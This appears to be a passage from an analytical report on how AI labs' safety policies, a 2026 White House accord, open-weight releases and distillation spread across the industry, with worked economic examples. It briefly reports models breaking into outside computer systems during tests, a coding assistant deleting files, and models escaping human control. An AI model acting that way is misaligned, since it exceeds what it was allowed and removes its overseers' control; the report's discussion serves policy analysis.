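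Some evidence suggests that the public rewards companies for taking a stand on principle. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that Anthropic climbed to the top of Apple's App Store chart after refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for certain purposes. But people who download an app during a political dispute may not care how its developer tests whether its models could help someone make biological weapons.

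Competition is best at fixing faults that customers notice. If a coding assistant deletes files, users complain and the developer quickly fixes it. A safeguard against pandemics mostly protects people who aren't customers, so a lab gains less by having one. Critics also object that competition on safety works slowly and doesn't affect labs that choose not to take part. They don't deny that it can help, and Anthropic also asks for regulation. The two sides disagree about how much a voluntary example achieves before there is a law, which can be roughly estimated from the dates on which labs adopted safety policies.

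### When labs adopted safety policies

A frontier safety policy is a document in which a lab lists dangerous abilities that its models might acquire, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and the safeguards it will need if they do. Anthropic published the first. The other labs followed over the next two years:

| Date | Lab and policy | Months after Anthropic | Government event around that time |
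|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 0 | White House voluntary commitments, from July 2023 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 3 | Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 8 | Seoul summit, May 2024 |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft and Amazon; xAI (draft) | 17 | Paris summit, February 2025 |
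| August 2025 | xAI (final version) | 23 | EU duties for general-purpose AI begin |

Between September 2023 and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had no final safety policy for 51 of their combined 115 lab-months (one lab-month is one month at one lab), or 44 per cent. Even if every policy had changed its lab's conduct on the day of publication, the race to the top would have left those months uncovered.

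The gap is wider among other developers. In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations that had published one by October 2025, eight months after the deadline, and only ten of the sixteen were among them. The missing six included Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, whose GLM models are among the most likely alternatives for users whom other labs turn away. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were not among the thirteen either.

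### Influence or a common shock

Every date in the table falls close to a government event, so the order of adoption can't prove that labs were copying Anthropic rather than responding to a common shock. The clearest example is February 2025, when four large companies published within weeks of one another. The Seoul deadline explains that timing much better than Anthropic's document, which was already 17 months old.

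Anthropic's policy may have been partly a response to the safety commitments that it and six other companies made to the White House two months earlier. Fifteen companies had made commitments by the end of 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

Later shocks had legal force. The European Union published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with its AI Act. xAI signed the code's safety chapter and published its final policy in August. Meta refused to sign, but it had already published a policy. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework.

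Subtracting the effect of every government event and crediting Anthropic with the rest could understate Anthropic's influence on Meta, though, because some of that influence may have reached Meta through governments. Governments also learned from the early policies, which GovAI describes as a foundation for laws in California, New York and Europe.

The evaluator can instead ask what would have happened without Anthropic's policy, and report a range. If the Seoul agreement would have contained the same deadline anyway, Anthropic didn't bring Meta's policy forward. If the Seoul deadline depended on Anthropic's example but California would have passed its law regardless, Meta would probably have had to publish by January 2026, so Anthropic brought Meta's policy forward by 11 months. If California's law also depended on Anthropic's example, the figure is higher. Interviews with the officials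 who drafted these texts would narrow the range more than any further statistics on dates.

Access for government testers has spread in a similar way. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let a US government institute test their models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI accepted such testing 21 months later, in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The practice again spread through the government. In August 2026, leading labs made another voluntary agreement with the White House. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy. It is also a problem for outside evaluators, who cannot tell whether a lab is following rules that only the lab and the government have read.

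### From a document to changed conduct

A lab can publish a policy and carry on exactly as before. To avoid counting that as a success, an evaluator can code each policy in steps:

1. Save every version with its date. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, four of them in the five months after version 3.0.
2. Split each version into separate commitments, such as testing for biological risk or hiring an outside reviewer.
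3. Score the content of each commitment: 0 if it is absent, 1 for a general aim, 2 for a specific action, and 3 for a specific action with a threshold or deadline that triggers it.
4. Score enforcement separately: 0 if the lab judges itself, 1 if it must disclose what it did, 2 if an outsider checks, and 3 if a regulator or court can impose a penalty.
5. Look for conduct in other records, such as test results and release dates, and compare it with what the lab did before the policy.
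6. Have two people do the scoring without seeing the labs' names, and report how often they disagree.

Suppose labs B and C both promise to test every model for biological risk before release, but nobody checks that they do. Each scores 2 for content and 0 for enforcement. B had tested four of its last five models and now tests all of them. C tested one in five before and still does. A count of documents would show two labs adopting the practice, but the share of models tested, averaged over both labs, has risen only from 50 to 60 per cent.

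A promise's enforcement score can change while its wording stays the same. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so a promise that used to score 0 or 1 may now score 3. The law also gives labs a reason to promise less, and an evaluator who scored only enforcement would miss that response.

In a few cases, outsiders can see a company act on its safety policy. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a danger threshold. Two months later, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, treating it as highly capable in biology. OpenAI may have followed Anthropic's example, but the dates fit equally well with a common cause, since both companies already had policies that called for such safeguards and their models were reaching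 similar levels of ability at about the same time.

### Clauses that let a lab match weaker rivals

Labs have also copied one another's exceptions. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen policies refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. These are the terms they found as of October 2025:

| Lab | Date | What the policy allows or takes into account |
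|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | It might lower safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Its adoption of safety protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones (removed in September 2025) |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if the threat would not occur without that particular model |
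| Microsoft | February 2025 | How much the model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | How much the model adds to publicly available research and tools |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones |

Anthropic's 2023 policy had a much narrower version, for an "extreme emergency" in which a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Google DeepMind kept some relative language after September 2025, which still lets it use weaker security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security.

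Safety policies took 17 months to spread from Anthropic to the other five companies, whereas relative-risk language took only six months after Anthropic broadened its clause. This comparison may overstate how readily companies copied the clauses, since four of the companies were publishing policies in February 2025 anyway. Some of the wording is also vague, and Amazon's phrase about existing tools may not refer to rival models.

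The clauses have a reasonable purpose, since a lab may spend a lot on safeguards that protect nobody if anyone can already get dangerous help from another lab's model. For deliberate misuse, matching the weaker lab's safeguards leaves total risk unchanged if three conditions hold: attackers know about the weaker model, they can easily switch to it, and they gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues think the first two are questionable and the third unlikely. An attacker may know only the most famous chatbot, or lack the hardware to run an open-weight model.

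Accidents are different because their number grows with the number of people exposed. Suppose labs A and C each have 100 million users. Each year, bad medical advice seriously harms five in every million users under C's weak safeguards and one in every million under A's strong ones, so 500 + 100 = 600 people are harmed. If A weakens its safeguards to match C's, the total rises to 1,000. The additional 400 people are A's users, who would not have been harmed if only C had weak safeguards.

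For misuse, suppose 50 people want help with a cyberattack. A's change gives them nothing new if all 50 already use C's model, but if 20 of them know only A's model, it gives 20 more attackers the help they wanted. The same clause can therefore be harmless for one danger and harmful for another, so an evaluator should assess it separately for each.

Risks from models acting on their own probably also grow with the number of risky models, and models that escape human control could make one another more dangerous.

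Even where matching a rival's weaker safeguards would be harmless, a lab has to know that the conditions for this hold. It must judge the rival's capabilities, the rival's safeguards and the effect of lowering its own safeguards. If each judgement is independent and has an 80 per cent chance of being right, the lab gets all three right only about 51 per cent of the time. Labs often keep their safeguards secret, and a lab under commercial pressure has an incentive to underrate a competitor's safeguards.

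OpenAI's clause has the strictest conditions. The company must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, conclude that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, publicly admit the change and stay more protective than the rival. The public admission lets an evaluator date the change and check the reasoning. But staying "more protective than the rival" is a weak requirement. If the rival blocks 60 per cent of dangerous requests, a lab that used to block 90 per cent could drop to 61 per cent and still meet it. The lab would then have to rely on its own estimate that overall risk had not meaningfully increased.

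Transport regulators in Europe often require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, whereas a relative-risk clause can tie a lab to the worst practice. The EU's Code of Practice seems to let labs compare themselves with open models when they decide how well to secure their weights. That makes sense, because a thief gains little by stealing weights if anyone can download similar ones. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the code permits the comparison for other safeguards. Courts may also reject the comparison. In some countries, several companies that exposed a worker to asbestos can all be liable, even if each can show that exposure from the others would have been enough to cause the disease.

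### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. On 24 February 2026 it replaced this policy with version 3.0, which begins with recommendations for the whole industry, then sets out Anthropic's own safety roadmap, its regular risk reports and their external review. Anthropic's commitments about competitors are in an appendix, which remained in July's version 3.4.

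Under the new policy, Anthropic will delay a dangerous model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as quoted by Axios. Based on Epoch AI's index alone, that condition for delaying could have been met in November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 broke the tie with OpenAI. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it has a significant lead and can also consider unreleased models, so outsiders can't know whether the condition was met at any given time.

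Anthropic's case for the revision is that a lab that pauses alone can raise total risk. A promise to pause alone might also have been hard to believe. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes in a personal capacity that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions mentioned abandoning key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. An evaluator who coded the 2023 promise carefully would have given it a low score for enforcement even before the revision.

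The drawback of the new condition is that it removes the promise when the race is closest. In some of the economic models, labs slow down only if they believe their rivals will too, so an unconditional promise could help persuade rivals to slow down. A promise that lapses when a rival draws level gives that rival less reassurance. Anthropic still promises to match its competitors if they can all show they have contained catastrophic risk. This could support mutual restraint, but it offers little if one competitor refuses.

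The revision is a spillover from Anthropic's rivals to the extent that their conduct caused it. To find out whether the revision then spread to other labs, an evaluator could code the policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta before and after February 2026 and look for new conditions about holding a lead. A change within a few months, in similar words and without a new law or summit to explain it, would be fairly good evidence of copying.

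### The White House Accord

The largest recent common shock in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" here is simply Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

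- internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they reveal.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding" and the text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law later.

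Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the idea for the pledge and circulated the draft, as *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported. Meta, which took 17 months to follow Anthropic's example, thus helped to set a standard for Anthropic. This could be a beneficial spillover. But a company that drafts its own rules is likely to choose ones it can easily meet, and *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

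The accord might also delay stricter rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished. If the accord delays a law in Congress by a year, the evaluator must subtract what the law would have achieved in that year from the accord's benefits.

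The original text had no timetable. In early December the six companies accepted one, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | Commitment | Evidence an evaluator could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety | Its members, powers and access to models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, scope and other business with the lab |
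| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical controls | The published roadmap |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place | The standards, and tests of whether staff follow them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | The date, and what the committee told the company to fix |

The first deadlines are still weeks away, so there is evidence of more precise promises but not yet of compliance. None of them is a deadline for auditors to finish their work. Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what makes one independent. Desai's company sells such audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the complaint is accurate. A lab could hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them, limit the audit to a narrow question, and report that it had passed.

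To use Microsoft and Amazon as a comparison group, an evaluator needs to know which companies already had an outside auditor in August. Leaders from both attended the White House lunch where the others agreed the accord, but neither company signed, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. If all six signatories have an outside auditor by January and neither of these two does, a permutation test gives a p-value of 1 in 28, or 3.6 per cent, because there are 28 ways to pick two companies from eight. The difference could partly predate the accord, though, because companies chose whether to sign, and those that already had auditors had less reason to refuse. Anthropic's policy, for instance, already provided for external review of its risk reports.

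In the months before the accord, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed that their models had got into outside computer systems during tests. The accord includes a commitment to prevent this. A lab that tightened its controls in the autumn may have done so because of the incidents rather than the accord. Records of when each lab approved the new controls would help to separate the two explanations. Even full compliance wouldn't necessarily slow the labs down. In Gan's model, for example, it doesn't.

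### When a lab shares its safety research

A lab can also make its rivals safer by publishing its safety methods. It may do this out of self-interest, since a disaster at any lab could bring regulation or public anger on all of them, and a physical catastrophe would harm them directly. Publishing also attracts researchers, lets outsiders find mistakes and may make the lab's method the industry standard. The lab gives up little competitive advantage if customers don't choose a model for that method.

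Critics worry that cheaper safety mainly helps less careful labs move faster. Their best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them motivated by safety, published an influential version in 2017. The method later helped OpenAI turn a language model into ChatGPT. It made models less likely to produce harmful answers, but also far more useful and easier to sell.

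Whether publishing a safety method helps depends on how much sooner a rival releases its model as a result. Suppose a careless lab would release a model in 12 months, with a risk index of 10 a year. A published method cuts the index to 6 but lets the lab release the model six months sooner. Over the next two years, the risk is 10 × 1 = 10 without the method and 6 × 1.5 = 9 with it, so publication helps slightly. If the method saved eight months, the two risks would be equal, and if it saved more, publication would increase the risk.

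| Time the method saves | Time in use over two years | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Method not published | 12 months | 10 |
| None | 12 months | 6 |
| 6 months | 18 months | 9 |
| 8 months | 20 months | 10 |
| 10 months | 22 months | 11 |

Supporters of sharing can reasonably reply that a careless lab may not have been waiting for safety work. If it would have released the model on the same day anyway, sharing doesn't speed up the release, and the whole reduction from 10 to 6 is a gain. The worry is more serious for labs that hold models back until they meet some standard, but even then some of the benefit may remain. In Gan's model, racing labs speed up when safety research improves, but this cancels only about a quarter to a third of the reduction in risk.

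Whether a safety method speeds up rivals' releases also depends on the type of method. A method that makes models follow instructions more reliably might speed up a release, but a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents is unlikely to do so by much, because it does little to make a model a better programmer. An evaluator can check rivals' system cards for the method, estimate when the rivals would have developed it themselves, and compare the time between the end of training and release before and after they adopted it. Labs rarely publish the date training ended, so this comparison usually needs their cooperation.

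Labs can share tests as well as methods. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models and published the results. Such tests make a lab with a relative-risk clause less likely to lower its safeguards because it wrongly believes a rival's are weaker. But if the rival's safeguards really are weaker, the tests may give the lab the evidence it needs to use the clause.

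## Measure what an open-weight release changes

An evaluator of an open-weight release has six effects to separate:

| Effect | What to compare, with and without the release | How it could change risk |
|---|---|---|
| Users switch from closed models | Use of each closed model | Lowers or raises it, depending on whose safeguards are stronger |
| People use AI for things they would not otherwise have done | Total use | More accidents and misuse, but also more defensive work |
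| Prices fall | The cheapest price for a given level of ability | More use, and less revenue for closed labs |
| Firms host or adapt the model | Use of the hosted and adapted versions | These firms can add safeguards or strip them out |
| Rivals speed up or delay their releases | Release dates and time spent on testing | Less or more time for safety work |
| Downloaders remove the safeguards | The model's answers before and after modification | People get help that the original would have refused |

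Lower prices lead people both to switch and to use AI more, so the effects overlap and the evaluator can't simply add up the harm from each row.

Safety tests of the released model measure only the last effect. A tester might ask the model for help with a cyberattack, train it further on examples in which it complies, and ask again. This is useful because the developer can't ban someone who runs the model on their own machine. But if the altered model completes 40 of 100 attack tasks, the tester still doesn't know how many attackers will use it, whether they would otherwise have used a model that completes 35, or whether a rival will cut short its own testing in response to the release.

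A simple comparison of open-weight and closed releases would mix the effect of openness with the effect of releasing a weaker model, because companies choose which models to open. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, find that a developer with a strong model generally prefers to keep it closed, since it can earn plenty by selling access. A developer with a weaker model may open it partly so that other firms will improve it.

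### Separate switching from new use

Economists separate switching from market growth by estimating how demand responds to prices. A model's *own-price elasticity* is the percentage change in its use when its own price rises by 1 per cent. Its *cross-price elasticity* is the percentage change when another model's price rises by 1 per cent, and is positive if the two models are substitutes.

Suppose closed labs A and B each handle 100 million requests a day. Another company publishes a model's weights, and B cuts its price by 30 per cent in response. If B's own-price elasticity is −1, its use rises to 100 × 0.7^(−1) = 143 million requests. The cross-price elasticity determines how many of the extra 43 million come from A. If that elasticity is 0.5, A's use falls to 100 × 0.7^0.5 = 84 million.

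| Cross-price elasticity | A's requests (millions) | B's requests (millions) | Switched from A | New use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 143 | 0 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 84 | 143 | 16 | 27 |
| 1 | 70 | 143 | 30 | 13 |

B's sales are the same in every row, so an evaluator can't separate switching from new use with B's data alone. The difference matters for safety. If B gives two harmful answers per million requests and A gives one, the middle row adds 70 harmful answers a day, 16 from switching and 54 from new use. An evaluator who looked only at B would count 86 a day.

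The example leaves out people who switch to the open-weight model itself. They are responding to a new product rather than a new price, so the evaluator also has to estimate how much users care about a model's ability and speed.

### Estimates of demand for language models

Most public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through one interface. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily use of 249 models there from January to April 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, but use of comparable models from DeepSeek and OpenAI did not obviously change. Use of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly, and use of similar models did not visibly fall, which Fradkin interprets as growth in the market.

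These are before-and-after comparisons on a marketplace whose daily traffic grew about fivefold in three months. A model could have lost many users to Gemini and still shown steady usage because new users replaced them. Fradkin also didn't estimate how demand responds to price.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated it in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, using 32,539 daily observations of open-weight models on OpenRouter. Several companies often host the same open-weight model at different prices, and since the weights are identical, a higher price doesn't mean a better model.

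| What the estimate accounts for | Own-price elasticity |
|---|---|
| Date | −0.55 |
| Date and differences between models | −1.08 |
| Daily changes in each model's popularity, and lasting differences between hosts | −1.11 |

At an elasticity of −1.11, a host that cuts its price by 30 per cent gets 49 per cent more use. But all of that increase could come from other hosts of the same model, so Demirer and colleagues expect total demand to respond less. Some of it may not reflect users' choices, because OpenRouter's software can automatically send requests to cheaper hosts. We therefore can't use the estimate to predict how many people would leave Claude for a cheaper DeepSeek model.

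Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026, revised in December) compare different models in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. They use weekly data on 261 paid versions sold on OpenRouter between February 2024 and May 2026, and estimate an own-price elasticity of about −0.7. This is probably too close to zero, because a seller whose customers cared so little about price could earn more by raising it. Better models tend to cost more, so if benchmarks miss some of their advantages, users will seem less sensitive to price than they are. Their other methods give values as far from zero as about −2. Across these estimates, a 30 per cent price cut would increase use by between 28 per cent and roughly 100 per cent.

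Zhang and colleagues estimate each model's share of OpenRouter's traffic, so even a precise elasticity from their study would not show how much use is new. They also tried to measure whether cheaper models lead developers to use more tokens per request, but the estimates ranged from slightly negative to slightly positive. New use is among the least well measured effects of an open-weight release, though it may be one of the largest.

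The study is more helpful for deciding how long to collect data. Developers take about five and a half weeks to make half of their eventual adjustment to a change in the available models. The speed depends on the task. A leading model loses half its share of programming use in nine weeks and half its share of role-play in about seven months, while its share of translation doesn't fall in the first year. Someone studying malicious code could therefore expect much of the switching within a few months, but someone studying companion chatbots would need to collect data for longer.

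Both ranges of estimates are for people who can switch easily. OpenRouter's data exclude people who use ChatGPT directly and large firms with negotiated contracts. Demirer and colleagues also examined business customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud service. In mid-2025 about half of them used a single model, and most of the rest relied on one model for more than 90 per cent of their use.

### Lower prices and new suppliers

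*How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, models a closed lab's pricing against a cheap open-weight rival. In the model, the rival wins the users who value AI least, while those who value it most stay with the closed lab. The closed lab's best response is to cut prices for the users in between.

Closed labs have rarely done this by changing the price of an existing model. Zhang and colleagues found that posted prices barely moved in the eight weeks after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, although R1 was far cheaper than comparable models. Yet the price of a given level of ability fell by about 71 per cent a year between 2024 and 2026, because new models offered more ability for the same price. An evaluator who tracks only the list prices of existing models would miss most of this fall. Tracking the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score is better, although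 that price would have fallen somewhat even without open-weight releases.

In 2025, closed models processed most of the tokens on OpenRouter, even though open-weight models with similar benchmark scores cost about 90 per cent less, according to Demirer and colleagues. The open-weight share of tokens rose from 25 per cent in January to 45 per cent in August, then fell back to 25 per cent by December.

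The pattern changed in 2026. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates weekly use on OpenRouter at three dates:

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

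A year after R1, the four labs' share had hardly changed. It then fell by 39 percentage points in six months, even though use of their models nearly tripled. An evaluator who stopped after a year would have found little displacement, but one who attributed the whole change up to July 2026 to R1 would be including the effects of many later models. We also don't know how much the four labs would have grown without open-weight competition.

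New suppliers make these effects harder to trace. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies running models for OpenRouter's users in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year. More than 20 of them served some of the same open-weight models. Each company can set its own price and decide whether to filter harmful requests. Other firms publish altered versions. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an August 2026 count by the model-sharing site Hugging Face of more than 150,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. An evaluator should test the most used versions, since a raw count gives abandoned experiments the same weight as popular products.

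### What share prices can show

Share prices react within hours, long before data on use are available. Taboga compared the market's reactions to DeepSeek R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. These are the changes from the close of trading on the first day of each window to the close on the last:

| | R1: 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3: 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
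| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | No data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| OpenAI (futures) | No data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | No data | −1.8% |

The American indices fell by almost the same amount each time, but different companies' shares fell most. DeepSeek reported very low training costs and charged $0.55 per million input tokens for R1, against $15 for OpenAI's o1-preview. Investors seem to have concluded that AI would need fewer chips. Kimi K3 offered a much smaller saving, as a standard set of tests cost only 29 per cent less to run on it than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Taboga suggests that investors saw K3's developer as one more supplier of expensive, capable models, which mainly threatened other Chinese labs without another large business. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent,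 which also develop AI but earn money in many other ways, hardly fell.

Taboga treats the returns as descriptive rather than causal. Both windows fell in an earnings season, and in July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip companies and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The returns in the table aren't adjusted for the wider market. Subtracting the Nasdaq's fall leaves Nvidia down 14 percentage points in January 2025 but only 1.5 in July 2026.

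DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, four days before the first window opens. Taboga chose the later dates because prices moved then, which makes finding a large reaction more likely. The July window covers the launch of Kimi K3 as a paid service, when Moonshot had scheduled but not yet released the weights, so it is weak evidence about the effect of publishing them.

Even a clean event study would measure only what investors expect to earn. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, so the fear of weak chip demand looks mistaken, although revenue might have risen more without R1. A share price also can't show whether a lab shortened its safety tests or where its banned users went.

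### Pressure on closed labs

Zhang and colleagues use their demand estimates to calculate how fast closed labs would lose share to open-weight models. An ability advantage of one standard deviation, measured across paid models, multiplies a model's share relative to the alternatives outside the main group by about 15.

Suppose every closed lab stopped improving while open-weight models kept advancing at the industry's usual pace. Each closed lab would then lose share at this yearly rate:

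pressure = users' sensitivity to ability × open-weight share × yearly progress

With a sensitivity of 2.74, an open-weight share of 19 per cent and progress of 1.03 standard deviations a year, the result is a logarithmic rate of about 0.53, equivalent to losing 41 per cent of one's share in a year.

During the sample period, the gap in ability between the best model and the best open-weight model narrowed from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. In the calculation, a narrowing of that size raises the open-weight share from 19 to 39 per cent and the pressure to 1.09, which is equivalent to losing 66 per cent in a year.

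The doubling of pressure is a model result, although the narrowing behind it was measured. The starting share of 19 per cent comes from the last quarter of the archived data, which already reflects much of the narrowing, so Zhang and colleagues count that part twice. The figure is also a poor measure of the open-weight share, because its category consists of free services, models without a matching benchmark score and many rarely used models, while paid open-weight models count as competitors in the main group. The category's share actually fell, from 27 per cent before May 2025 to 15 per cent afterwards. Taboga's figures make it likely that pressure on closed labs grew in 2026, but neither study establishes that it doubled.

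### The openness trap

A government might require labs to share more so that other firms can build on their models. Xu and colleagues show how a lab's pricing could undo the benefit. In their model, an app company buys access to an established lab's AI and adapts it for its own customers. Openness makes the AI cheaper to adapt. The app company also learns from experience, which makes it cheaper to stay with the same lab.

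In a second period, a rival lab arrives. Anything the first lab has disclosed also makes the rival's AI easier to adopt. The first lab keeps its customer only if

learning strength × first-period use ≥ openness

When learning is strong, the lab charges a low fee in the first period because heavy use then will keep the customer later. Under a full-openness rule, the lab will lose the customer anyway, so it raises the first-period fee to earn what it can before then. An *openness trap* occurs when the harm from this higher fee exceeds the benefit of easier adaptation.

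The formulas give these results for the values in Xu and colleagues' main illustration and a learning strength of 0.26. Welfare here means the companies' profits plus the benefit to users.

| | Lab chooses its openness | Full openness required |
|---|---|---|
| Openness (maximum 1.5) | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| First-period fee | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| First-period use | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Second-period use | 13.6 | 14.1 |
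| First-period welfare | 29.6 | 16.6 |
| Second-period welfare | 129.1 | 137.5 |

The lab was already sharing nearly everything, so the rule barely increases openness, but it multiplies the fee by five. Welfare falls by 13.0 in the first period and rises by 8.4 in the second, so total welfare is about 3 per cent lower.

In this illustration, the trap occurs only over a small range of learning strengths. Learning strength can range from 0 to about 0.267, and the rule lowers welfare only above about 0.257. At 0.25, the rule raises welfare by 6 per cent. Xu and colleagues also find that the trap can disappear if the app company's experience helps it use the rival's AI. Much of that experience probably carries over when both labs' services work with the same software, though prompts and tests may still need adjusting.

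This welfare measure leaves out accidents and misuse, and an evaluator who included them might count a fall in use as a benefit. The model is most useful as a warning to check prices as well as disclosure. If a new rule makes labs share more and their fees then rise, the evaluator should find out whether firms are building fewer products.

### Distillation

Closed releases have spillovers too. A lab that keeps its weights private but sells access may still help rivals catch up through *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The new model won't necessarily have the stronger model's safeguards.

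In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this to Claude on an industrial scale. Taboga's summary describes more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and about 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed roughly 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot and said they targeted coding, using software tools and reasoning in multi-step tasks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 later did best in the same areas. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into K3. The claims remain contested, and Anthropic competes with all three companies.

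Those who think distillation explains much of the narrowing gap can point to this overlap. Taboga also cites Virpratap Vikram Singh of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, who argues that distillation may let Chinese labs match benchmark scores they could not have reached on their own.

Taboga gives two reasons to doubt that copying is enough. First, small errors build up over long tasks. If a copy has a 1 per cent chance of departing from its teacher's approach at each step, it has a 10 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten steps and a 63 per cent chance in a hundred. A copy trained only on the teacher's successful work hasn't learned how to recover from a mistake. Second, labs increasingly hide their models' intermediate reasoning, which would be the most valuable material to copy.

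Kimi K3's results fit neither extreme. It came second to Claude Fable 5 on a test of long business projects, where pure imitation should work worst. Moonshot could have used Claude's answers as a starting point and then trained K3 by trial and error. Both steps might then have been necessary, in which case no fixed percentage of K3's ability would be due to distillation.

An evaluator could learn more by checking how the gap between open-weight and closed models changed after closed labs shut down large groups of fraudulent accounts or began to hide their models' reasoning. If distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, it should widen again in the next generation of open-weight models, especially in the skills the accounts had targeted. Until someone checks this, the public evidence is enough to make distillation a plausible contributor, but not to estimate how much it contributed.

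### Does openness slow the race?

Supporters of openness can argue that if anyone can download a nearly equal model within months, a lead is worth less and labs have less reason to cut corners to get one. In Gan's model of the race, labs that immediately share every finding slow to the pace that a common rule would set. Critics reply that a release gives dangerous abilities to careless people and forces the leading labs to move faster so that they still have something to sell.

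Whether a release weakens the incentive to race depends on whose profits it reduces. In Gan's three-lab baseline, a racing lab would accept a month of delay only if the delay removed at least 8.3 per cent of the hazard. Under Gan's formula, a release that cuts the leader's extra prize by a third lowers that threshold to about 6.8 per cent, so labs become more willing to wait. If the release instead cuts what every surviving lab keeps by a third, the threshold rises to about 9.8 per cent and labs become less willing to wait.

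The share prices from July 2026 fit the second case better, since Z.ai and MiniMax lost far more of their value than the American leaders did. For the reasons already given, this evidence is weak, but it counts against assuming that an open-weight model mainly hurts whoever is ahead.

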